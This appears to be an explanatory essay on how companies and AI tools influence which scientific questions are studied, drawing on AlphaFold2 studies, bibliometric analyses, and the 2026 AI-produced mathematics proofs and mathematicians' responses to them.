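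*A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020), by Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, found that companies concentrated on methods that need a lot of data and computing power, and did less work on other approaches and on AI's effects on society. Companies may have chosen those methods because they worked best, as the later success of large models suggests, but that doesn't explain why they studied social effects less.

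For a time, AI companies competed for scientists partly by letting them publish. In 2017 eight Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. All eight eventually left the company. OpenAI used the design to build ChatGPT, which became a serious threat to Google. Google had a much better use for the transformer than Xerox had for the graphical interface, but a rival still reached the mass market first.

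Leading companies have since become more secretive. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month delay for strategically important papers on generative AI and made it harder to get approval to publish. Secrecy also affects what outsiders study. In Feder's *Bell Labs parent merges into communications giant*, one person warned that with fewer papers from industry, other physicists don't know which problems are considered important. University AI researchers may likewise spend years on a problem that a company has already solved or abandoned.

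### Are AI companies the new Bell Labs?

AI companies do fund some basic science. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold project predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and the company made them free to use. Two of the company's scientists received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. AI companies have also recently produced proofs in mathematics.

One of the main reasons AT&T could support many sciences at Bell Labs was that so many discoveries might improve a telephone network. A company that sells general-purpose AI has an even wider range of uses for what it learns. Progress in biology or mathematics can improve its systems or show customers what those systems can do. It may therefore be willing to pay for research that a specialized company would reject.

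AI companies have less secure income than AT&T had when it funded Bell Labs. Regulators let AT&T recover its research costs from telephone customers, whereas AI companies compete for customers, and money they spend on science could go toward the next model. Google comes closest to AT&T's position because of its profits from search advertising. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and in 2025 declined to break up the company.

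Google has no general duty to share its inventions like the one AT&T had for its older patents after 1956. DeepMind withheld the code for AlphaFold 3 when it described the system in 2024. After scientists objected, it released the code, but only for noncommercial use. AI companies do support basic science, and may support more of it as research gets cheaper. Bell Labs kept some of its physicists for more than twenty years after AT&T lost its monopoly, but had to let most of them go when its parent company ran short of money. No leading AI company has yet had to decide whether to keep funding basic science when money is short.

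## Whether AI tools have narrowed or widened the questions scientists study

Scientists may shift toward the questions that AI tools make much easier to answer. In Gans's theory, as *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarizes it, AI of limited power favors incremental research, and only highly capable AI favors novel work. The measured effects are also mixed. Papers that use AI methods cover a narrower range of topics than other papers, but one of the most widely used AI tools in biology seems to have led scientists to study proteins they used to neglect.

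### AI methods in 41 million papers

The largest study, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), covers 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. To find the papers that used AI, the researchers trained a language model on papers from AI journals and conferences, then used it to classify every title and abstract. It identified 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. Experts labeled 1,320 papers by hand to check the model's accuracy. Its F1 score, which combines the share of AI papers it found with the share of its picks that were right, was 0.875 out of a possible 1. For example, it wrongly identified an earth science paper that used the word "deep" to describe uncertainty rather than neural networks.

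This method misses any use of AI that the title and abstract don't mention. It also mostly captures older techniques, such as programs that sort images or find patterns in measurements. Hao and colleagues found similar results in papers published since 2023, but consider those results preliminary.

Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and led their first project 1.37 years sooner. If AI caused these differences, scientists would have a strong personal reason to choose questions that suit AI. But Hao and colleagues count anyone who has published even one paper using AI as a user, so scientists who write more papers have more chances to be counted.

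A supplementary test suggests that much of the threefold gap in output between scientists who use AI and those who don't comes from who adopts it. Hao and colleagues matched 11,019 scientists who began using AI in the third year of their careers with 1,926 who had received similar numbers of citations by then but never used it. By the tenth year, the AI users published 9.61% more papers a year and received 24.45% more citations. Even these differences could reflect ambition, money or well-connected colleagues.

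To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used another language model to turn each title and abstract into 768 numbers, which work like coordinates on a map. Papers on similar subjects are close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers at random from a field, calculated the average position *c*, and found the distance from *c* to the farthest paper:

range = max |*p*ᵢ − *c*|

where *p*ᵢ is the position of paper *i*. They repeated this 1,000 times and did the same for papers that didn't use AI. The median range was 4.63% smaller for the AI papers. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of some 200 subfields. The measure depends on the single most unusual paper in each sample, but a separate measure also showed that AI papers were less evenly spread across topics.

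Hao and colleagues describe this as AI shrinking the range of topics that scientists study. That claim goes further than their evidence, which compares AI papers with other papers rather than science with AI to science without it. If a few geologists start using neural networks on satellite images and everyone else carries on as before, the AI papers will cover few topics, but geologists will still study everything they did before. The field narrows only if scientists leave other topics for ones where AI helps. AI papers may also look alike partly because they describe similar methods.

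Any group of papers that share a method might cover a narrower range of topics than the rest of its field. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) partly tests this, using work published between 2004 and 2024. In most fields, the five most common topics made up a share of AI papers about 20 percentage points higher than their share of other papers. Papers that used other methods were about as diverse as papers that reported no method. AI papers do seem unusually concentrated, although "other methods" combines many techniques and so may look more diverse than any one of them would.

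The availability of data seems to explain part of this. AI use was more common in topics whose papers often mentioned data, and the correlation rose from 0.24 before 2015 to 0.43 since 2023. AI use had almost no correlation with whether funders favored AI papers on a topic. If this is right, the people who decide which data to collect and share may have more influence over where scientists use AI than the people who award grants. The measure of data availability is crude because it counts words such as "dataset", which AI papers use often anyway. Even among topics with similar amounts of data, AI papers still covered a smaller range.

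Hao and colleagues also measured how often papers that build on the same earlier paper cite each other. The share of pairs in which one paper cited the other was 22% lower when the earlier paper was an AI paper. Work that built on AI papers covered a slightly wider range of subjects than work that built on other papers, but the researchers may have been less aware of each other. Some pairs were so close in subject that the researchers may have been duplicating work, as in Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, where researchers crowd into the same problem.

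### AlphaFold2 as a natural experiment

A tool's effect is easier to separate from its users' characteristics when everyone gets the tool at once. In July 2021, Google DeepMind released AlphaFold2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, the small molecules that form its chain. Determining one shape by experiment can take years and cost $100,000 or more, and laboratories had solved fewer than 0.1% of known proteins this way. DeepMind and a European laboratory put the first 365,000 or so free predictions online at once and the rest of the 200 million over the next year.

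Three studies of what happened next seem to contradict one another. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) examined both experiments and the wider research that uses protein structures. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) and *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) concentrated on experiments. All three used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive in which scientists must deposit a structure before publishing a paper about it, but their main comparisons differ in several ways.

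| Study | Main outcome | Comparison | What counts as new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill and Stein | Papers about proteins, other than those reporting structures | Unsolved and solved proteins, before and after the release | A protein with no experimental structure before the release |
| Sun and colleagues | Share of experimental projects on new proteins | The trend before the release and the trend after it | A protein from a group (at least 70% similar) with no structure more than a year old |
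| Mohnen and Gans | Number and type of structures deposited | Proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts well and those it predicts badly, before and after the release | A protein's first structure, the first in its family, or an overall shape not yet in the archive |

### More papers on neglected proteins

Research papers did shift toward unsolved proteins. Hill and Stein followed 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024. After the release, the number of papers about unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25% relative to papers about solved ones, depending on how they counted papers that covered several proteins. By 2024 the difference was 35 to 40%. But before the release, the average solved protein had received 9 to 18 times as many papers as the average unsolved one. If an unsolved protein had one paper for every ten about a solved protein, a 40% gain would raise that to only 1.4 for every ten.

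AlphaFold2 probably caused at least part of this shift. The number of papers on the two groups had grown at similar rates before the release, and by 2024 papers about unsolved proteins were about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold2. Hill and Stein also compared very short proteins just above and below the minimum length for a prediction. Research on those with predictions increased more, but the estimate for 2024 ranges from a doubling to a 200-fold increase, so it shows only the direction of the effect.

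One of these papers came from the biochemist Andrea Pauli's laboratory. The group knew that Bouncer, a protein on zebrafish eggs, was essential for fertilization, but not how it recognized sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein whose structure nobody had solved and which nobody had linked to reproduction. The group then proposed that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a complex that recognizes Bouncer, and confirmed this by experiment.

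Sun and colleagues found a similar shift in papers that use protein structures. By 2025, the share of these papers that studied genes with no experimental structure was 5.6 percentage points above its earlier downward trend. They also looked at 6,981 human genes that Stoeger and colleagues' model of scientific attention had identified as potentially understudied. The share of papers on those genes had been falling for years and leveled off after 2021. Free structure predictions may have weakened the habits that kept scientists working on familiar genes, without any funder having to pay them to switch.

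Hill and Stein counted published tests of whether candidate drugs act on a protein, and found no detectable shift in early drug development toward unsolved proteins in the first three years. The estimate is imprecise, and drug companies never publish many of their tests. One possible reason for the lack of a shift is that scientists must first learn what the newly predicted proteins do and whether they matter in disease. Hill and Stein think this is more likely than the possibility that laboratories had already solved the most promising proteins, because an NIH program estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15% of them.

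### More experiments, but on which proteins?

Hill and Stein found that laboratories deposited structures at about the same rate before and after AlphaFold2's release, while Mohnen and Gans report a 41% increase. These findings are compatible because the 41% is an estimated difference between proteins, not a rise in total deposits. The difference is between a protein that AlphaFold2 predicts confidently along its whole length and one that it can't predict confidently at all. Few proteins are near that lower extreme, since AlphaFold2 confidently predicts 87% of the average protein. The estimated difference between the best-predicted and worst-predicted quarters of proteins is 14%.

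On the same full-length comparison, follow-up structures of already solved proteins rose by 64%. These often show the protein in a different position or attached to another molecule, such as a drug. Laboratories expanded this work most on proteins they had studied themselves. The increase was larger in companies (248%) than in academic laboratories (72%), but companies started from a far smaller number and the difference could be due to chance.

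AlphaFold's predictions make some experiments easier. In X-ray crystallography, the most common way to determine a protein's shape, scientists work backward from a pattern of scattered X-rays. This is much simpler if they can start from the known shape of a similar protein. Before the release, scientists used this shortcut about 40 percentage points less often for proteins with no close solved relative than for proteins with one. Hill and Stein found that by early 2024 the gap had fallen below 10 points. When scientists used the shortcut for a protein without a close solved relative and reported their starting shape, that shape came from AlphaFold more than half the time.

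This should encourage experiments on unfamiliar proteins, and Sun and colleagues think it has. Before the release, the share of projects on new proteins fell by 1.2 percentage points a year. Afterward it stayed roughly level, and by late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the old trend. The change occurred mainly among papers that cite AlphaFold2 and proteins with confident predictions. AlphaFold2 may have halted a decline, but the study doesn't show a rise. The 4.4-point estimate also assumes that the decline would otherwise have continued at the same rate.

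Scientists also seem to use AlphaFold2 on difficult proteins. The structures in papers that cite it are less accurate on average, but the difference disappears when Sun and colleagues compare experiments with equally detailed raw data. This suggests that the structures are less accurate because the proteins are harder to study, rather than because relying on AI makes experimenters careless.

Mohnen and Gans found no increase in first structures. They estimate that first structures fell by 31% for fully predicted proteins relative to unpredicted ones, but they treat this figure cautiously because part of the decline began before AlphaFold2. The first structures that laboratories produced were more often of proteins similar to solved ones. By the same comparison, the first structure in a protein family became 49% less common, and structures with an entirely new overall shape became 62% less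 common. Structures showing a known protein in a new position became 41% more common.

### What remains in conflict

Different definitions of "new" explain part of the disagreement. A protein that is 60% similar to its closest solved relative would usually count as new for Sun and colleagues, who group proteins at 70% similarity. Mohnen and Gans group them at 50%, so they would usually count its structure as the first for that protein but not for its family. If laboratories switched to proteins like this from ones less similar to any solved protein, Sun and colleagues' measure could stay the same while the number of newly solved families fell.

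Papers about proteins can also increase while experiments to determine their structures decrease. Once a free prediction shows a protein's shape, biologists can study what the protein does without waiting for a laboratory to determine its structure, and laboratories have less reason to do so. A fall in the number of first experimental structures may therefore mean that scientists can use AI predictions for the shapes of proteins and move on to other questions about them.

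One conflict is harder to explain. Sun and colleagues found that the decline in novelty stopped among proteins with confident predictions but not among the rest. Mohnen and Gans found that confident predictions led to many more follow-ups but no more first structures, which should have reduced the share of new proteins. The two studies use different samples, and only Mohnen and Gans adjust for features such as a protein's length and how much attention it had already received. The trend Sun and colleagues found also reflects anything else that changed after 2021, such as laboratories returning to normal after the pandemic. Applying both measures to the same proteins would show how much these differences matter.

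It is also unclear whether experimenters avoid proteins that AI already predicts well. Hill and Stein found little change in the average confidence of predictions for the proteins laboratories chose to solve. But they cite a 2026 paper by Qian, which found that experimenters had moved away from the best-predicted proteins within narrow classes.

Comparing AlphaFold2's users with other scientists doesn't show whether the tool widened the questions they study. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science: Emerging Evidence from AlphaFold 2*, found that researchers who built on AlphaFold2 submitted 45 to 49% more experimental structures, and that these were more novel. They matched researchers on their earlier records but could not rule out that users differed in their resources or priorities. The same problem affects Sun and colleagues' finding that papers citing AlphaFold2 study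 38% more new proteins than other papers, because scientists who have already chosen an unfamiliar protein have more need of a prediction.

### Who pays for the next AI system's data

Even if AI can now predict most protein shapes, the first structure solved in a protein family is still useful as training data. AlphaFold2 learned from roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had made public by April 2018. A structure from an unsolved family could help a later system predict many related proteins, but the laboratory that produces it gets little of the benefit. Arrow described the same problem for a first discoverer who is never paid for contributing to someone else's discovery.

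Mohnen and Gans write a laboratory's payoff from an experiment as π + θτ. π is what the experiment is worth to the laboratory now, τ is the value the experiment's data add to later AI systems, and θ is the share of τ that the laboratory or its funder takes into account. Society's payoff is π + τ, so the laboratory's payoff falls short of society's by (1 − θ)τ. In the following illustration, θ is 0.1.

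| Experiment | Value now (π) | Value to later AI (τ) | Laboratory's payoff | Society's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up on a solved protein | 10 | 2 | 10.2 | 12 |
| First structure of a remote protein, before AlphaFold2 | 11 | 6 | 11.6 | 17 |
| First structure of a remote protein, after AlphaFold2 | 8 | 6 | 8.6 | 14 |

Before AlphaFold2, the laboratory solves the structure of the remote protein. A free prediction then makes that experiment less valuable to the laboratory, so it chooses the follow-up, although society would still gain more from the remote structure. The laboratory would choose the remote protein again only if θ rose above 0.5.

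Mohnen and Gans did not estimate τ and don't claim that AlphaFold2 left society worse off. Later systems also need follow-up data because AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's main shape but not how it moves or what it binds to. Developers can train a system partly on its own confident predictions, as DeepMind did with AlphaFold2. But a system trained mostly on familiar protein families could again predict those best, which would draw the next round of experiments to them too.

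A public funder could pay for the missing experiments, and NIH has done something similar. From 2000 to 2017, its Protein Structure Initiative chose proteins from large families in which nobody had solved any member's structure, whether or not biologists had an immediate use for them. Each structure cost about $66,000 to $138,000, and fewer than 3% of the chosen proteins reached the archive. AI developers also have a reason to pay, because they would capture more of τ than a laboratory does. But they would then choose the proteins, and could keep the results from rivals and other scientists.

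### Engineered mice and a motion sensor

Some research tools that became cheaper or easier to obtain well before AlphaFold2 also widened what scientists studied. In the late 1990s, NIH reached agreements with DuPont that made it easier for academics to use certain genetically engineered mice covered by the company's patents. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray et al., 2016) compared research that used these mice with research on other engineered mice that the agreements did not affect. Easier access attracted new researchers and led to a greater variety of research paths, and scientists did not create fewer new engineered mice.

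In November 2010, Microsoft began selling Kinect, a motion sensor for its game console, for about $150. Programmers soon connected it to ordinary computers, which gave researchers a cheap way to automate motion-tracking work. In *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, Furman and Teodoridis (2020) found that researchers then produced more ideas and moved further from their earlier subjects. The effects were stronger among those who had not worked on motion sensing before. Myers estimated that NIH would have to pay a great deal to make scientists change topics, but these researchers moved without being offered a grant to do so, because the sensor had made switching easier.

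### When cheaper tools widen inquiry

Wide access seems to be one condition for a tool to broaden research. AlphaFold2's predictions were free, a sensor cost less than most laboratory equipment, and the mouse agreements removed restrictions for academics. Newcomers could use these tools without first becoming specialists. Many of the AI methods in Hao and colleagues' study needed a large dataset and someone who could train a model on it, which gave scientists a reason to keep studying topics with plentiful data.

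A tool must also help more with unfamiliar problems than with familiar ones. Sun and colleagues express this help as the chance of success with the tool divided by the chance without it. For example, a scientist might choose between a familiar problem worth 100, with a 60% chance of success, and an unfamiliar one worth 400, with a 10% chance. If both require the same resources, the familiar problem is the better choice, with an expected value of 60 against 40. A tool that raises the chances to 72% and 20% changes the expected values to 72 and 80, so the scientist switches to the unfamiliar problem. A tool that raises them to 90% and 12% gives 90 and 48, which makes the familiar problem even more attractive.

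AlphaFold2 is probably closer to a tool that favors unfamiliar problems, at least for biologists who use structures. Its predictions cover nearly every known protein, and Hill and Stein found that its confidence scores were almost as high for proteins with unsolved structures as for those with solved ones. But DeepMind decided what to leave out of the database they studied, which excluded viral proteins for safety reasons and very long proteins because of the computing they would need. DeepMind also chose to make the predictions free. A company can therefore influence what scientists study through a tool's price and coverage.

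People still chose the questions in all of these cases. When AI agents propose questions themselves, their ideas are more concentrated than human papers in the same area, according to *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*.

Free access and broad coverage also don't guarantee wider research at every stage. Scientists kept creating new engineered mice after access improved because one mouse doesn't replace the next, whereas a predicted structure partly replaces the experiment that would have revealed it. AlphaFold2 seems to have widened the research that uses protein structures, but experiments on the most remote proteins may need separate funding.

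## Who picks the problems for automated research in 2026

Biologists who use AlphaFold2 still choose their own questions and do their own experiments. In mathematics, AI systems now do most of the work on some of the hardest problems, so the field offers early evidence about who chooses the questions when AI does the research. The people behind the best-known results of 2026 mostly worked at OpenAI or Anthropic, and they mostly took up questions that mathematicians had made famous long before.

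### Where the problems came from

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when *n* points lie in a plane. He conjectured that the number can grow only slightly faster than *n*. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. According to OpenAI (2026), the company gave the model a collection of Erdős's problems to test whether its models could contribute to research, and did not single this one out. Its staff chose the collection, and this problem made the news because the model solved it.

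One mathematician played a more direct part in work on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on the spacing of prime numbers. Pagel (2026) recounts in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof on November 20 after repeated attempts with the company's model Claude. In this kind of project, Pagel writes, the agents propose strategies, try many in parallel and abandon dead ends, while the mathematician frames the question and guides the work. Alpöge had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, in July. In November, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University showed that the Navier–Stokes equations for moving fluids can break down without any outside force, a stronger result than one OpenAI had announced in September.

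In October, OpenAI released a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Douglas, Gross and colleagues, who are outside experts, reviewed it in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026). They accepted the proof but said that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work behind it. On November 23, first Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

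| Problem | What made it prominent | Who took it up with AI | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit-distance conjecture | Erdős posed it in 1946 and offered a prize | OpenAI, in a test on a collection of Erdős problems | Disproved in May |
| Navier–Stokes | Clay Mathematics Institute prize list, 2000 | OpenAI, then Alpöge and Buckmaster | Solved in September, more strongly in November |
| Existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory | Half of a problem on the Clay list | OpenAI | Proved in October |
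| Riemann hypothesis | Riemann posed it in 1859, and it is on the Clay list | Alpöge at Anthropic | Proved in November |
| VP ≠ VNP | Open since the late 1970s | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately | Proved in November |

The companies paid for the work, but mathematicians and physicists had already posed all five questions, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had promised $1 million for each problem on its list. The person who picks problems inside a company may come from the same community, as Alpöge does. A company that hires mathematicians takes on their taste in problems, much as Bell Labs took on the taste of the physicists it hired.

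### Trying four thousand problems

When research labor is cheap enough, a company hardly needs to choose which problems to work on. On October 6, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model got results on roughly 9% of them. About two-thirds of those results were full solutions, and most of the others settled special cases.

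Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the computing behind an average result cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost about the same, the entire list cost between $400,000 and $4 million. The upper figure is about what Myers estimated it would cost to move biomedical scientists 30% away from their usual topics. The comparison favors AI because mathematics needs no laboratory, but it suggests how little someone now has to spend to get a question studied.

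Some questions still take so much computing that someone has to choose which ones to pursue. One October paper proves that the zeta function, whose zeros are the subject of the Riemann hypothesis, has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had never been able to rule them out. OpenAI said this result did not come from its standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that it used far more computing than the other results.

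A list of solved problems is also a poor record of what a company chose to work on, because it leaves out the failures. When OpenAI published ten solutions at the start of August, Willison (2026) pointed out that the company didn't report how many other problems it had spent money on without success. The October release included a count of attempts. According to Leech and colleagues, the success rate based on that count was far below the 45% that OpenAI had announced earlier. How capable a model looks may therefore depend a good deal on who draws up the list of problems.

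### Fame, checkability and use

OpenAI says it works on mathematics because the field is a good test of reasoning, since the problems are precise and people can check a proposed proof. For a company that wants to know whether its next model is better than its last, having answers that are easy to check matters more than the answers themselves.

Checkability helps explain why companies chose mathematics, but it explains their choice of problems less well, because mathematicians can in principle check any proof, including proofs of theorems nobody cares about. OpenAI also did not restrict itself to proofs that a machine had already checked. In October, only 42% of its results came with a complete version in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify a proof line by line.

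Within mathematics, fame is a better predictor of which problems AI gets results on. The October results include 90 of the 500 most important open problems, according to a ranking made by AI systems. Even if OpenAI gave its model all 500, it got results on 18% of them, compared with about 8% of the other 3,500. Perhaps famous problems are no harder for AI than obscure ones, or perhaps OpenAI tried harder on them. But three-quarters of the problems in the release are not in the top 500, and many are known only to specialists. Experts had already identified all of the problems as worth solving. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes the August problems as of substantial interest to their mathematical communities, and the company said there had been no progress on the main result for any of them for at least a decade.

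Problems that experts have long failed to solve are convincing tests, since nobody can say that they were easy or that the model had memorized the answers. Less famous problems can also test a model. In February, mathematicians ran a challenge called First Proof, for which they selected ten research-level questions that were unlikely to be in any model's training data. The models solved more than half, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). But a company whose model solves a problem that has been open for 80 years also gets publicity.

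Scientific usefulness explains the fewest choices. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical implications of any of the October results, although he had no doubt that some of the ideas would become useful once people understood them. Leech and colleagues rate the practical value of the zeta function result as "none". Cryptography is an exception, because anyone who relies on encryption benefits from knowing whether it has weaknesses. In July Anthropic spent about $100,000 having a model look for weaknesses in encryption methods, and according to Willison, the model's instructions said that the company was "not looking for low hanging fruit". Companies have rarely explained why they chose a particular problem, so the argument that fame drives their choices rests mainly on the pattern of results.

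Choosing famous, checkable questions has a drawback even when the answers are right, because a computer can check whether an answer is true but not whether anyone has learned why. Almost nobody doubted the Riemann hypothesis, which computers had confirmed for the first 12 trillion relevant cases. Mathematicians wanted a proof largely for the ideas it would contain. Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and he estimates that a readable version would take more than 250,000 pages. Pagel expects it to contain new links between branches of mathematics, but nobody knows where they are.

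The person who chooses the problem may also give up control of the method. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked for many years toward a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can find approximate solutions to hard problems. The October release contained a proof. Her husband, Aaronson, reports that it relies on a strange new code, which she compared to the work of aliens, and that she still thinks a proof using a more natural code may exist. The search for that proof now depends on people like her, because a company that wanted the conjecture settled has no further reason to pay for one.

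### Crowding around the same problems

Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day, so both had paid to answer the same question. They had both worked on Navier–Stokes too. Hopenhayn and Squintani describe this kind of crowding, and a shared list of famous problems makes it more likely. Duplication can still be useful because two proofs may contain different ideas, but the second proof of VP ≠ VNP added little certainty because both came with Lean versions.

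People outside the companies also seem to be crowding into a few areas. Torres (2026), in *No. 027* of the newsletter The Hallway Track, cites a count in which mathematics preprints rose by about 79% in the year to August 2026, faster than in any other field. The growth was concentrated in combinatorics and metric geometry, which have many short, precisely stated problems of the kind Erdős liked. AI probably accounts for much of this growth, though the count alone can't establish it.

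In September remarks that Willison quotes, Terence Tao compared good open problems to a non-renewable resource that people are now mining. He also warned that a rumor that someone is working on a problem can set off a huge AI effort to solve it before the original project has time to mature. Mathematicians would then have good reason to keep their best ideas to themselves. Companies that took their research problems from an open community would have fewer to choose from, and might rely more on questions that AI systems propose.

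### An explicit rule for biology

Biology had no equivalent of the Clay list, so in September 2026 Samuel Rodriques, of the AI research organizations FutureHouse and Edison Scientific, presented twelve "Millennium Problems for biology". According to Torres, the list has an explicit rule that a standard laboratory must be able to check each answer against an objective, measurable endpoint within days to weeks. Rodriques called the list "the last reasonable eval for AI in biology", where an "eval" is a test of what AI systems can do.

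The rule suits that purpose, and it leaves the final judgment to laboratory scientists instead of another AI model. It also excludes a large part of biology and medicine. A laboratory that takes two weeks to check an answer can check about 25 in a year, one after another, while the early prostate cancer trial that Budish and colleagues describe took 18 years to check one. Questions about preventing diseases of old age would qualify only if researchers had already established a surrogate endpoint that responds quickly. Questions about how a forest recovers from fire would not qualify, and neither would those that need an instrument few laboratories own.

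Questions with no agreed endpoint also fail the rule. In September Anthropic reported that about 950 Claude agents had searched a sequence database for 21 hours and found an unfamiliar enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Human scientists then studied its biochemistry but have not yet determined its function. Nobody could have written a test for that question in advance because nobody knew the enzymes existed. Answers to some AI safety questions are similarly hard to check.

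A list like this does harm only if sponsors treat the best tests as the most important questions. They might, since OpenAI's unit-distance result in mathematics came out of a test. One remedy is to choose test problems partly for their importance. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, a set of open problems for AI, contributors rate how significant a solution would be, and Epoch AI tries to spread the problems evenly from moderate interest to major breakthroughs. Each problem still needs a program that can check any proposed solution. Checking is easiest when the problem asks for a specific object, such as a grid of numbers with certain properties.

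New ways of checking answers can also open excluded questions to automated research. Lean lets computers check general arguments as well as specific objects, and only 21% of the problems in OpenAI's October release were settled by a counterexample. A funder that wants AI to work on a neglected biological question may get further by paying for a faster way to test the answer than for the research itself.

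### How mathematicians responded

In June 2026, two weeks after the unit-distance result, a group of researchers published the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which sets out guidelines for ethical and transparent use of AI. Sloman (2026), in *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, described it as a set of rules to keep AI from overpowering people in the field. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and The Washington Post later counted more than 2,300 signatories. According to Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026), the declaration holds that mathematicians can choose whether and how to adopt AI in their research. That choice covers their own work but gives them no say over what a company does with its computers.

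In September, mathematicians came closer to having a say in which problems are picked. OpenAI had begun training a new internal model on August 28, and within a few weeks the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. The company approached several mathematicians about forming an external advisory board. They instead set up an independent group of nine at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), whose members include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) stresses that members are unpaid and that nobody from a company takes part in their discussions.

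AGMAI surveyed mathematicians and received more than 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. Because the group expected companies to continue, it also recommended how to publish the results. For each solution, a company should disclose the prompts, the time and the cost, and explain how AI came to work on that problem. For a large release, the company should also say how it chose the problems and how many of comparable difficulty it failed to solve.

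OpenAI followed some of this advice a week later. It published a count of attempted problems and an estimate of the computing it had used, but it released prompts for only ten results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* doesn't explain how the company selected the 4,000 problems. It also in effect rejects the group's first request, arguing that OpenAI has to keep evaluating internal models on mathematics to build better tools for scientists. The mathematicians had no visible influence on which problems OpenAI chose.

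The results may also affect what mathematicians study next. OpenAI plans to fund workshops, conferences and special programs on understanding major results produced by AI. AGMAI wanted companies to provide such money, but it wanted existing nonprofit institutions to decide who gets it, because it believes the companies that produced these proofs should not direct the effort to understand them. Mathematicians who spend the next few years digesting 372 results will be working on subjects that OpenAI helped to choose through its list, even if nobody at the company instructs them.

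The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) called the release a demonstration of power rather than scholarship and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," the association wrote. Aaronson replied that anyone may solve open problems, including a company that people hate. He said the association had not explained why holding back would serve the public and not just mathematicians' careers.

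Aaronson is right about the questions, since mathematicians had published them and offered prizes. But an open problem also gives students something to learn on and a field a reason to develop new theories, and a sudden answer can take away both. Neither side has measured how much of a problem's value comes from the answer rather than from the years of work toward it.

Others have welcomed the results. Gowers called the unit-distance proof a milestone, and Noga Alon, who had heard Erdős lecture on the problem many times, called it an outstanding achievement. Thomas Bloom gave a qualified yes to the question of whether it had taught mathematicians something new, because it showed that number theory is more relevant to such geometric questions than they had suspected. By August, several research groups had built on the proof. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto has expressed both hope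 and alarm. After First Proof, he wrote that the technology was very likely "bigger than the computer". In August he gave a talk at OpenAI's offices titled "The End of Mathematics", and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes him as fearing that human expertise in the subject could disappear.

Wider access would let more people choose their own problems. OpenAI has offered 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free use of its best public models. Pagel describes a Stanford physicist, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, who spent months working with one of those models on a candidate quantum theory of gravity. But the October results came from a model that outsiders could not use. Aaronson expects such abilities to spread quickly to anyone with a subscription. If they do, a company's advantage over an individual mathematician will be mainly a head start, though a few months is long enough to work through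 4,000 problems.

Hofer (2026), in *Who Will Lead Mathematical AI?*, argues that mathematicians who withdraw in protest will leave the decisions to companies, engineers and government agencies. People who run large programs may believe that AI can do all the mathematics they need, and so invite mathematicians only after choosing the goals, to check results or organize data. He writes that this belief will affect who gets invited whether or not it is correct. He wants mathematical societies to set standards and claim a part in choosing priorities while these are still negotiable.

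### The Genesis Mission

Hofer argues that research priorities are negotiable, citing the Genesis Mission, the US government's program for AI in science. According to notes from a 2026 National Academies meeting, Japan joined "on condition that AI for math be included as a priority area". Hofer infers that mathematics would not otherwise have been included. If this second-hand account is accurate, Japan used its participation to change the research agenda of an American program.

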